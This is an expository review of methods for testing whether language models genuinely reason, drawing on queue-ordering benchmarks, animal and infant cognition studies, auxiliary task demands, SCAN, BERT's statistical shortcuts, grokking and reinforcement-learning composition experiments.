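With up to 1,024 people, reasoning almost eliminated the effect of rewording. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to 98.4% of reworded prompts and 98.8% of repeated ones, so rewording made hardly more difference than asking again. Without reasoning, the two rates were 11 points apart. Qwen3.5-27B improved similarly. With extended reasoning, it correctly answered at least 99.6% of the questions it finished in either wording, but it ran out of its 24,000 tokens on many others. If those are counted as wrong, it scored 87.0% on the original prompts and 79.1% on the reworded ones.

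With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94% of the original prompts right and 65% of the reworded ones. The figures imply that 62 of the 200 pairs went from right to wrong and 4 went the other way, so the rewording consistently lowered accuracy, whereas GPT-5-mini's answers changed in both directions. Invariance needs correcting for chance agreement because a model can score highly by repeating one answer. At low effort, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to about nine prompts in ten, so it had the highest invariance of the four rows at this size but a κ of only 0.05.

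GPT-5.4's score dropped between 1,024 people and 2,048, but the length of the queue may not be the only cause. Jiang and Zhai point out that the program also reworded the longer problems differently. In the GPT-5.4 test, up to 1,024 people, it reworded a block of sentences at the back of the queue and usually left those at the front alone. With 2,048, each sentence had a separate 50% chance of being reworded. When Jiang and Zhai compared block and scattered rewordings of the same queues, accuracy was lower with the scattered ones in 43 of 50 combinations of model and vocabulary, by up to 7.7 points. That is much less than the drop in GPT-5.4's score, but the comparison used shorter queues. Testing GPT-5.4 at high effort on scattered rewordings of 1,024-person queues would help to separate the effects of length and rewording.

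Someone should also check a few of the 2,048-person prompts by hand, because the eight-person sample prompt that Jiang and Zhai print contains an error. It says "Mark is behind Donna" where the queue requires "Donna is behind Mark", so its answer does not follow. This error cannot have been common in the main test, since GPT-4.1 answered all 200 reworded 16-person prompts correctly. The 2,048-person results do not rule out frequent errors in those prompts.

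### One sentence is enough

The more serious weakness is that every question is about the two ends of the queue. The people at the front and back each appear in only one sentence. In the four-person example, the only sentence about Amy is "Amy is in front of Bob". Anyone who notices this can conclude that Amy is at the front and answer the question without linking any sentences, and the same method works with 1,024 people.

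Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. Because of it, a model may succeed on a long queue without following a chain of 1,023 steps, and accuracy may fall with length because it is hard to find one sentence among a thousand. In a way this makes the failures worse, because the models had an easy method and did not use it reliably. Even without the shortcut, right answers would not prove that a model chains the links, since people and animals solve such problems by placing the items along a mental line, as Singh (2026) notes in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*.

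An easy fix would be to ask about two people in the middle of the queue. Each appears in two sentences, once in front of someone and once behind someone, so no single sentence gives the answer unless they are neighbours. The experimenter could then vary the distance between the two people and the length of the queue separately.

Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogLab*, had already built a program that can do this. It generates problems about sizes and ages, networks of friends, syllogisms and family records. The experimenter can set the number of people or things, the order of the sentences and the amount of irrelevant text. In one task, friends pass messages to each other, and the model has to work out the number of steps between two people.

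When the two people were direct friends, one sentence contained the answer, and models found it almost equally well in networks of every size. With more steps between them, most models did well in networks of 10 people, but in larger ones they were reliable only up to about six steps. For GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, adding people up to a total of 70 reduced accuracy little further when the path was shorter than about six steps. Adding people also lowered accuracy much more than adding the same amount of irrelevant text. So the number of steps seems to matter in its own right, which Jiang and Zhai's questions about the ends cannot show. The six-step limit is out of date because the models are from 2024, but the method is still useful.

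*ReCogLab* also qualifies the finding that shuffling does little harm. Liu and colleagues found that nearly all models did better when the sentences followed the order of the items, and that even reverse order helped. Jiang and Zhai's original prompts were already in random order, so shuffling them replaced one random order with another.

Liu and colleagues also tested models on facts they had already learned. Models did best on statements such as "whales are larger than minnows" and worst when the problem reversed them, where some scored below chance. Accuracy fell in between when random strings replaced the names. Jiang and Zhai's test uses first names, which carry no such expectations, so it would miss this kind of reliance on content. But Liu and colleagues report accuracy for each setting, not whether a model still answers the same problem correctly when its wording changes. A study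 that combined Liu and colleagues' control over distance with Jiang and Zhai's paired scores would improve on both.

### Refuting and certifying

Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it correctly answers every problem in the family, in every equivalent wording. A single failure shows that a model doesn't meet this condition, but no number of successes can show that it does, because the problems can be arbitrarily large. Even at a single size, a model that answers all 200 test problems correctly could still have a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

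Jiang and Zhai take the notion of competence from the linguist Noam Chomsky, but their condition is stricter than the usual notion, which allows for occasional slips. By their condition, GPT-5.4 at high effort lacks competence even on queues of up to 1,024 people, because it got about 2 of 1,800 original prompts and 11 of 1,800 reworded ones wrong. Most people would fail the condition too. Failing it shows that a model isn't perfectly reliable. Whether it also counts against the underlying ability depends on how common the errors are and whether they follow a pattern. GPT-4.1's tendency to answer yes to left/right questions is much stronger evidence against the ability than GPT-5.4's roughly 13 errors.

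High scores on an early version of the test were misleading because the program printed the list of names in queue order, so a model could read the answer off the list. A version of Qwen3.5-9B that Jiang and Zhai had trained on such prompts scored 100.0% on the originals and 99.9% on the reworded ones, with queues of up to 2,048 people. Rewording the sentences did not expose the shortcut because it left the list unchanged. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the list, the scores fell to 62.3% and 66.1%. Qwen3.5-27B, which had no such training, also did better on the originals with the ordered list (90.5%) than with a shuffled one (77.3%). All the main results come from prompts with shuffled lists.

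## Comparisons with people and animals

Psychologists gave children and animals problems like Jiang and Zhai's queues long before anyone gave them to language models. They call the step from "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is in front of Cal" to "Amy is in front of Cal" a transitive inference. Infants and animals cannot explain their choices or follow written instructions, so researchers have had to find other ways to tell an ability from a shortcut.

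### Transitive inference in animals

In a typical experiment, an animal sees two pictures at a time and gets food if it chooses the right one. It learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Then the experimenter shows it B and D together for the first time. An animal that has worked out the order should choose B.

A test with A and E would be too easy because A brought food every time in training and E never did, so the animal could choose A without any idea of an order. Jiang and Zhai's questions about the two ends of a queue have a similar weakness. A test with B and D avoids this problem because each brought food in one training pair but not in another.

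*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) cites studies of transitive inference in monkeys, rats, fish and wasps, and one in which a simple neural network made transitive choices. In a typical test, an animal is rewarded for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and is then offered B and D. Since such varied animals and a simple network can make transitive choices, choosing B may not take much reasoning. The animal may prefer B because choosing it has been rewarded more reliably. A is always rewarded, so the animal learns to pick A over B and seldom picks B without getting food. C is not always rewarded, so the animal more often makes the mistake of picking D over C. To test this explanation, an experimenter can add many trials in which the animal is rewarded for choosing D over E. An animal that goes by past rewards should then switch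 to D, while one that has learned the order should still choose B.

In *Principles of animal cognition for LLM evaluations*, a case study on transitive inference that Mitchell recommends, Rane and colleagues apply methods from animal research to language models. Unlike an animal, a model may already know the facts in a question, so *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses invented names in its transitive-inference problems. *CheeseBench* (2026) recreates published rodent experiments and, as in the originals, gives the model only rewards to learn from. *How do we generalize?* (2021) describes experiments that make comparisons between people and animals fairer by rewarding both and not telling the people to make an inference.

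### Helpers and hinderers

A long dispute about infants shows how much testing a claim about an ability may need. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom started it with *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). They showed infants of 6 and 10 months a wooden puppet with googly eyes that tried to climb a hill. A helper pushed the climber up in one scene, and a hinderer pushed it down in another. Most infants then reached for the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral puppet, and a neutral puppet to the hinderer. The researchers ran controls for simpler preferences, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that infants judge others by how they behave.

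Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that in the original experiment the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push but not after the hinderer's, so the infants may have chosen the helper just because they liked the bouncing. The team repeated the experiment with three groups of 16 infants. When the climber bounced only after the helper's push, 12 chose the helper; when it bounced only after the hinderer's, 12 chose the hinderer; and when it bounced both times, 8 chose each. Parents kept their eyes shut, and the experimenter who offered the puppets did not know which was which, so neither could give the kind of cue that the horse Hans used.

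These groups were small. If infants chose at random, at least 12 of 16 would pick the helper about 4% of the time. The reversal between the first two groups is better evidence, since chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time.

In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied with experiments that set bouncing against a social cue, and argued that infants prefer the helper when the climber gazes towards its goal. Scarf and colleagues' puppets may not have seemed to be trying to reach a goal. But when Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the original study with detailed advice from Hamlin, in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024), which Hamlin co-authored, reports that 37 laboratories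 ran the hill experiment together and found no significant preference. It concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates suggested, does not exist, or develops later.

The later paper *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, from 2026, reports that infants do look longer at helpers. It used a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measured looking instead of reaching, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Reaching gives one choice per infant and may be a noisier measure than looking.

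Mitchell recounts this story up to 2024 as an example of what AI research lacks. She says such exchanges are common in psychology but rare in AI evaluation. The difficulty of the experiments is not a good reason for their rarity in AI, since a language model is much easier to retest than a baby, at least while its developer keeps it available.

### Mitchell's six principles

From cases like this, and from her own experiments on models, Mitchell draws six principles for evaluating a cognitive ability:

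1. Watch for the tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that appears to smile is terrified.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design control experiments for the alternatives.
3. Vary the test materials, to find out whether the result is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism that produces the answers.
5. Distinguish competence from performance.
6. Analyse the errors, and treat negative results as worth publishing.

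The sixth matters because accuracy alone would have hidden GPT-4.1's bias towards yes on Jiang and Zhai's left/right questions.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, cited by Scarf and colleagues, argued that anyone who explains an infant's success by a simpler process must provide evidence for that process. By the same rule, anyone who explains a model's success by memorisation must provide evidence that the model memorised the answer.

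### When failure does not mean inability

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy after it is covered with a cloth. He concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers think infants this young do understand this, but forget the toy or cannot yet coordinate the movements needed to uncover it.

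Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for success without competence, as when a student passes by cheating. They say researchers tend to overlook the opposite, as when a student knows the subject but fails because of nerves.

An auxiliary task demand is a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds such a demand, because the solver also has to understand the stories. Using larger numbers makes the test harder without adding an auxiliary demand, because handling larger numbers is part of arithmetic. A test with fewer auxiliary demands is therefore not necessarily easier overall.

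Asking a language model a question can itself add a demand to a test. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two ways of testing knowledge of language. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is" as the next word. Or the researcher can ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Asking tests both whether the model has learned the grammar and whether it can report on it.

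Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with prompting it, using six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families and tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. The direct method nearly always gave the best results. The less a prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. So a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammar. The study used only three kinds of prompt and left out worked examples, which might have narrowed the difference.

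Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted from research on children that if a task's extra demands hide ability, they should hurt weaker models more, just as they hurt younger children more. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For analogies and for problems with a tempting wrong answer, they compared having the model write out the answer with having it choose between given options. For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking the model a question with reading its probabilities directly.

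The difference between the harder and easier methods shrank significantly as models got larger, except on problems with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia models did not follow the general pattern. Hu and Frank also tested the model OLMo 7B at ten stages of training, and the easier methods revealed its abilities earlier.

Some of the apparent hidden ability may be guesswork. A model that guesses at random will sometimes choose the right option, but will hardly ever write the right answer unaided. In one problem with a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Small models gave correct answers slightly higher probability than tempting ones, but gave much higher probability to answers that were neither, so this preference is weak evidence of reasoning. Guessing is less of a concern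 for the grammar results, because it scores 50% under both methods.

Reading probabilities is also of limited use with current commercial models because developers often withhold them. For a reasoning model, the probability of an immediate answer doesn't reflect what the model could work out in a chain of thought.

### Anthropocentric bias

Researchers often warn against anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human qualities to machines without enough evidence. Millière and Rathkopf use "anthropocentric bias" for the opposite mistake of holding models to human standards without justifying those standards, and they describe two forms of it.

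Auxiliary oversight means assuming that a model which fails a test must lack the ability. Besides task demands, Millière and Rathkopf argue that limits on computation can make a capable model fail. One experimental model could repeat its internal processing before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for home-made lamps because something was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks". GPT-5.4 scored much higher on Jiang and Zhai's queues with reasoning turned on, which seems to be a similar case. A model may also fail because memorised answers interfere with a general method it has learned.

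Mechanistic chauvinism means assuming that a model lacks real competence because it does not solve a problem the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf would count a general method of addition as competence even if no person uses it, but not a table of memorised sums, which is useless for sums it does not contain. On this view, Gemini's rule of ranking objects by size and colour number was a bad answer to its ConceptARC puzzle because it failed on the new grid, not because no person would have thought of it.

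Comparisons can also be unfair when people get more help than models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

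The examples may have taught the models the skill instead of revealing it, and the training may have done the same for the people. Giving both equal help makes the comparison fair but does not show what either could do beforehand. An experimenter could reduce this problem by using only simple sentences in the examples, which would explain the task without showing how to handle nesting.

### Excuses that can be tested

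Auxiliary demands give a model's defenders more excuses for its failures, so a sceptic can object again that no failure will ever count.

In 2023, the linguist Roni Katzir argued, as Hu and Levy report, that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because, unlike people, it cannot correct its mistakes when given more time and resources. That argument no longer holds for reasoning models, which often do better with more time for a chain of thought, but researchers could still be too quick to excuse a model's failures as lapses in performance.

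Spelke's rule also applies to excuses, so anyone who blames a model's failure on a task demand should provide evidence. Removing the demand should raise the score while still leaving the reasoning to the model. Adding the same demand to a task the model does well should lower its score. Removing the demand also shouldn't help a system that lacks the ability. If it does, the change may be giving away the answer. An excuse is more convincing if it predicts a new result, as Hu and Frank's did.

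Millière and Rathkopf call a demand genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. An experiment can show that a demand lowers performance, but whether it is auxiliary depends on how researchers define the ability. Webb and colleagues treat counting along a shuffled alphabet as separate from drawing the analogy, while someone else might say that following the alphabet is part of the analogy. It is best to settle the definition before seeing the scores.

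### Mistakes that people make too

People did better than most models on altered riddles, shuffled alphabets and ConceptARC's images, but they also fall short of the four criteria. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough comparison of human and model errors in logic, in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. A content effect is a change in accuracy that depends on what a problem is about rather than its logical form.

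People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. For example, they are more likely to accept "All roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" than "All roses are flowers and some flowers are tulips, so some roses are tulips." Both arguments have the same form and are invalid, because the flowers in the second premise need not include any roses. In an older experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

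A similar effect appears in the Wason selection task, in which the solver has to decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. In one version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. In another, each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21.

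| Letter version | Drinking version | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Beer | Yes, the other side may break the rule |
| F | Soda | No, the rule does not apply |
| 3 | 25 | No, nothing on the other side could break the rule |
| 7 | 16 | Yes, the other side may break the rule |

People often choose D and 3, the cards that the rule mentions, but do much better on the version about drinks. Even mathematicians got fewer than half of the abstract problems right in one study.

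Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so that models could not have memorised them, and gave them to people and five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models did well whatever the content. On syllogisms like those about roses, people and all five models were more accurate when logic and common belief favoured the same answer. On the Wason task, realistic rules significantly helped people and three of the models, and the other two models showed weaker signs of the same effect.

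The people did not do significantly better than chance on the Wason task overall. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate and made different errors. They chose the two cards named in the rule less often than people did, and more often chose a card like F, to which the rule does not apply. The pattern of errors depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers, so it is only modest evidence that models and people go wrong for different reasons.

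Content effects do not rule out reasoning, just as people's answers to the question about Moses and the Ark do not. But the fact that models and people share these effects does not show that the models reason, because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. All five models also predate reasoning models, and the researchers scored them by the probabilities of the possible answers, so the models had no chance to write out their reasoning. People who answered more slowly did better, which suggests that a chain of thought might help models. This would be easy to test by giving the same problems to a current model with reasoning on and off.

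Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the resemblance. The models may have picked up human mistakes from their training text. Or, like people, they may have learned to expect believable conclusions, an expectation that is usually right because most of what people write is believable. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers suggest changing a model's training data and checking whether the content effects change too.

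## Models trained on data the experimenters control

Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing a model's training data to see whether its errors change, but anyone studying a commercial model from outside cannot do this. Fascendini and colleagues could not see their models' training data, so they had to infer memorisation from how well the models continued riddles. A researcher who trains a network from scratch can be certain that a test item is new and can check whether a shortcut would have worked on the training data.

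### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. The commands use only 13 words, and there are six actions:

- "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP
- "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP
- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

They trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads a command one word at a time, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

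| Training commands | Test commands | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" by itself, and commands about the other actions | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" by itself, and commands about the other actions | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The random split tests models on little new material. No test command appears in the training set, but the halves of a test command usually do, joined to other halves. One network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right.

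Anyone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice", but the networks almost never did. They could use "turn left" in new commands because the training set contained its action, LTURN, in many other commands, such as "walk left". The action JUMP appeared only in the one-word command "jump". Even with "turn left", one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left".

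The test may be unfair to the networks. Their training data contained "jump" by itself about 10,000 times and never in a longer command, which was some evidence that the word doesn't combine with others. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) similarly attributes the failure to real biases in the training set, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had already examined part of this objection by adding longer "jump" commands to the training set. The score on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had a rule for "twice" should not have needed so many. The objection therefore explains the score of 1.2% better than it explains the slow improvement.

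In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), the same team tested new arrangements of words that the networks had already learned to combine, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably, but according to *Compositionality decomposed*, the team still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally.

### Practice with many small languages

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, asked whether a different kind of training would help. They began with people, who had to learn a tiny invented language by studying examples. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "kiki" reversed the order of whatever stood on either side of it. To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a person has to take three steps:

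1. Split the phrase at "kiki" into "wif blicket dax" and "lug".
2. Translate the first part as green, red, green and the second as blue.
3. Put the second part first, which gives blue, green, red, green.

Twenty-five adults studied 14 examples and answered 10 new questions. They got 80.7% right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples.

The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated words and rules, a few examples and some questions. Because word meanings changed between episodes, the network had to learn how to work out meanings from examples and combine them, which is called meta-learning. They then fixed the network's parameters and gave it the human task, whose rules they had kept out of training. The most systematic network from ten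 training runs got 82.4% right, and 77.8% for longer answers.

The network matched people closely partly because Lake and Baroni had replaced some of the correct answers in its training data with typical human mistakes, at about the human rate. When the same network gave its most probable answer instead of sampling, it got every question right. That perfect score is better evidence of systematicity than the 82.4% it scored when sampling, which shows that a network can also imitate people's mistakes.

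They also tried a simpler form of this training on SCAN, in which the meanings of the words changed from episode to episode. The error rate on "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%, but the network still failed every command that needed a longer sequence of actions than any in its training data.

So a standard network can be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a network's architecture does not guarantee systematicity, and the results support them on that point, because the same transformer passed or failed the "jump" test depending on its training. Lake and Baroni say that the ability came from the training rather than the architecture, and that it doesn't extend to kinds of episode the network has not practised. But people may also acquire some of their systematicity through practice, as Lake and Baroni suggest for children learning words.

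*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result with a different task, in which a meta-trained network inferred rules about colours and animals from examples and then combined them.

### A procedure that BERT could have learned

A network might fail a test of reasoning because it is too small to hold a correct method. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ruled this out for BERT, the early language model that Harding and Sharadin discuss. Their problems state some facts and if-then rules about a person and ask whether something follows. For example:

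- Facts: Alice is happy. Alice is kind.
- Rules: If happy, then calm. If happy and rich, then proud.

"Alice is calm" follows, so the answer is true. Nothing establishes that Alice is rich, so "Alice is proud" does not follow and the answer is false. The real problems had up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and took up to six steps to solve.

Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's parameters by hand. The first layer sorted out the text, and each later layer applied every rule whose conditions had been met and added the conclusions to the facts. This version solved every problem that took up to ten steps, so BERT had more than enough capacity. They then tried to get BERT to learn a correct method from examples, which they generated in two ways:

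- Rules first: a program picks facts and rules at random, then works out which adjectives follow.
- Answers first: a program decides at random which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that fit.

Either program can produce any problem of this type, and a correct method works on all of them. They made 560,000 problems with each.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
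|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both sets together produced high scores on both. But when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first program so that conclusions could be proved in more ways, the score at six steps fell to 55.2%.

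One shortcut BERT had learned was to count the rules. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules more often have the answer "true". In the rules-first set, the answer was true for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This correlation follows from logic, not from a flaw in the program, and almost any natural collection of such problems will have some version of it. Zhang and colleagues call the number of rules a statistical feature, meaning a simple statistic of a problem that is correlated with its answer. The correlation differs between the two sets, so a model that relies on it will do worse when the set changes.

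To confirm that BERT used the number of rules, the experimenters made a balanced rules-first set, in which true and false were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the original model's score fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this. The balanced problems may also be slightly harder, since a second model trained on the balanced set scored 94.4% on it and 97.0% on the ordinary one. But the original model's score fell by almost three times as much, so it probably used the number of rules.

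The second model also did better on the answers-first problems, scoring 68.1% at six steps instead of 57.3%, so the number of rules explains only part of the failure. Other features include the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and removing several at once soon becomes impractical. Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". To balance 1,000 of these, a researcher can keep only the 92 false ones and 92 of the true ones, so the program has to generate more than five times as many problems as needed. Also fixing the average rule length and the number of rules raises this to about 56 times as many.

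Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That seems right for the model trained on the answers-first set, which did little better than chance on two-step problems from the rules-first set. The conclusion may be too strong for the model trained on the rules-first set, which scored over 99% on both sets for problems of up to two steps. It may have learned a sound method for short problems and relied on statistical patterns for long ones.

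### Inference that appears late in training

If a network learns a shortcut first, more training may still replace it with a general method. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on single facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on two-step facts that follow from them, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The actual training facts linked 2,000 invented entities at random. The researchers tested the networks on two-step facts left out of training, which the networks had to complete without writing down the intermediate step.

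After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training facts right, but its accuracy on the new facts had never exceeded 9.2%. An experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that it had only memorised the training facts. After about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on the new facts was almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. In one experiment, the training set contained 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step facts, so memorising everything means storing about 314,000 facts. A general method needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. The network memorises first because that is quicker to learn, but the training procedure penalises large parameter values and so gradually favours the method that stores less. If this is right,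 the network should generalise sooner when there are more two-step facts for each single fact, and it did. With 18 for each, it reached 96.7% on new facts before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding more data in the same proportions made no such difference.

The network never learned to combine facts that appeared only individually in its training data. Wang and colleagues left 5% of the single facts out of every two-step training example, and the network still scored zero on combinations of these facts after 2 million training steps. They attribute this to the order of the layers. The network looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Training puts a copy there only if some example uses that fact as a second step.

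This explanation fits the results of another task, in which the network had to compare two entities, for example by age. It can look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so it doesn't need second copies. After long training, it correctly compared entities whose ages had appeared in its training data only as single facts.

A test item in these experiments can therefore be new in two ways. It may combine facts that the network has practised combining with other facts, or it may include a fact that the network has never combined with anything, like "jump" in SCAN. Networks trained in the standard way often succeed on the first kind and fail on the second.

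### Written steps and new combinations

Neither BERT nor these transformers wrote out their reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out theirs while applying two operations to strings of letters. One is the rot-13 cipher, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

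Zhao and colleagues trained a model on three of the four ordered pairs that two operations can form. When they tested it on the fourth, its score fell from 100% to 0.01%. Its written steps were right but its final answers were wrong, apparently because it was following the most similar pair from its training.

The opposite happened when they trained a model to apply the cipher and then move the letter, and tested it on the reverse order. All its written steps were wrong because it kept to the order it was trained on, but all its answers were right because the order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). Scoring only the answers would have made the transfer look perfect.

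Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that fails when problems differ from the training data. They support this with a theorem, which says that with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 to 1. But this is only an upper limit. If the test pair never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible error. The theorem is then compatible with complete success as well as complete failure.

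The experiment also did very little to encourage a general method, because a model can easily learn three pairs as three separate tasks. By contrast, Lake and Baroni's meta-trained network was trained on 100,000 sets of rules and handled new ones. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a small share of examples of the missing pair, about 0.015%, quickly fixed the failure. They take this as more evidence that performance depends on similarity to the training data. It could equally mean that the model had already learned most of what it needed for the missing pair.

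### Reinforcement learning and skills in combination

Reinforcement learning, the usual training for reasoning models, might teach a model to combine its skills in new ways, or it might only make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. To find out, an experimenter needs to know which combinations the model has practised. For example, suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter. A model that has learned each separately should be able to work out that g(f(abc)) is cbaa.

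*OMEGA* (2025) reports mostly negative results from mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored over 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. A model with 69% accuracy on each skill would solve about 48% of the combined problems if its errors were independent. Performance on the combined problems improved somewhat when the two skills were conceptually close and training had strengthened both enough.

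Lifan Yuan and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 conference paper. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), they showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has, but *Select and Improve* describes its own results as in tension with theirs. In its experiment, models solved chains of problems in a finite number system, where each answer feeds into the next problem. When a model's initial training included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended its skill to chains of three to five. The same reinforcement learning did not improve a model that had learned the individual problems but no chains.

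One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen until the model succeeds at least once. If a model gets 16 attempts at a problem and succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, it has a 56% chance of solving the problem at least once. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.16%. Whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills may therefore depend on how often the model does so by chance beforehand. Researchers could test this by measuring that rate, and by starting the second model on chains of two instead of three to five.

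The answer also depends on what counts as a new combination. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses Yuan and colleagues' string functions and counts a combination as new only if it was absent from both the initial training and the reinforcement learning. The prompts name the functions without defining them, so the model has to rely on what it has already learned about each one. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) puts all orderings of the same functions in either the training set or the test set, so that a model can't be trained on one order and tested on another. But its initial model is trained on all 441 ordered pairs of 21 functions before it is given chains of four or five, so the experiment can show that later training lengthens the chains a model can handle, but not that it creates the ability to chain functions.

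### From small networks to large ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that small networks trained on artificial data may not resemble the strongest language models. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network had about 1.4 million parameters, while even the models in *GSM-Symbolic* that critics considered small had billions. McPheat and colleagues wrote *DecompSR* in ordinary English because, they note, artificial languages may not be typical of language models' training data. Text from a large part of the internet includes thousands of new words used in new sentences, so a model trained on it gets many more relevant examples than SCAN provides.

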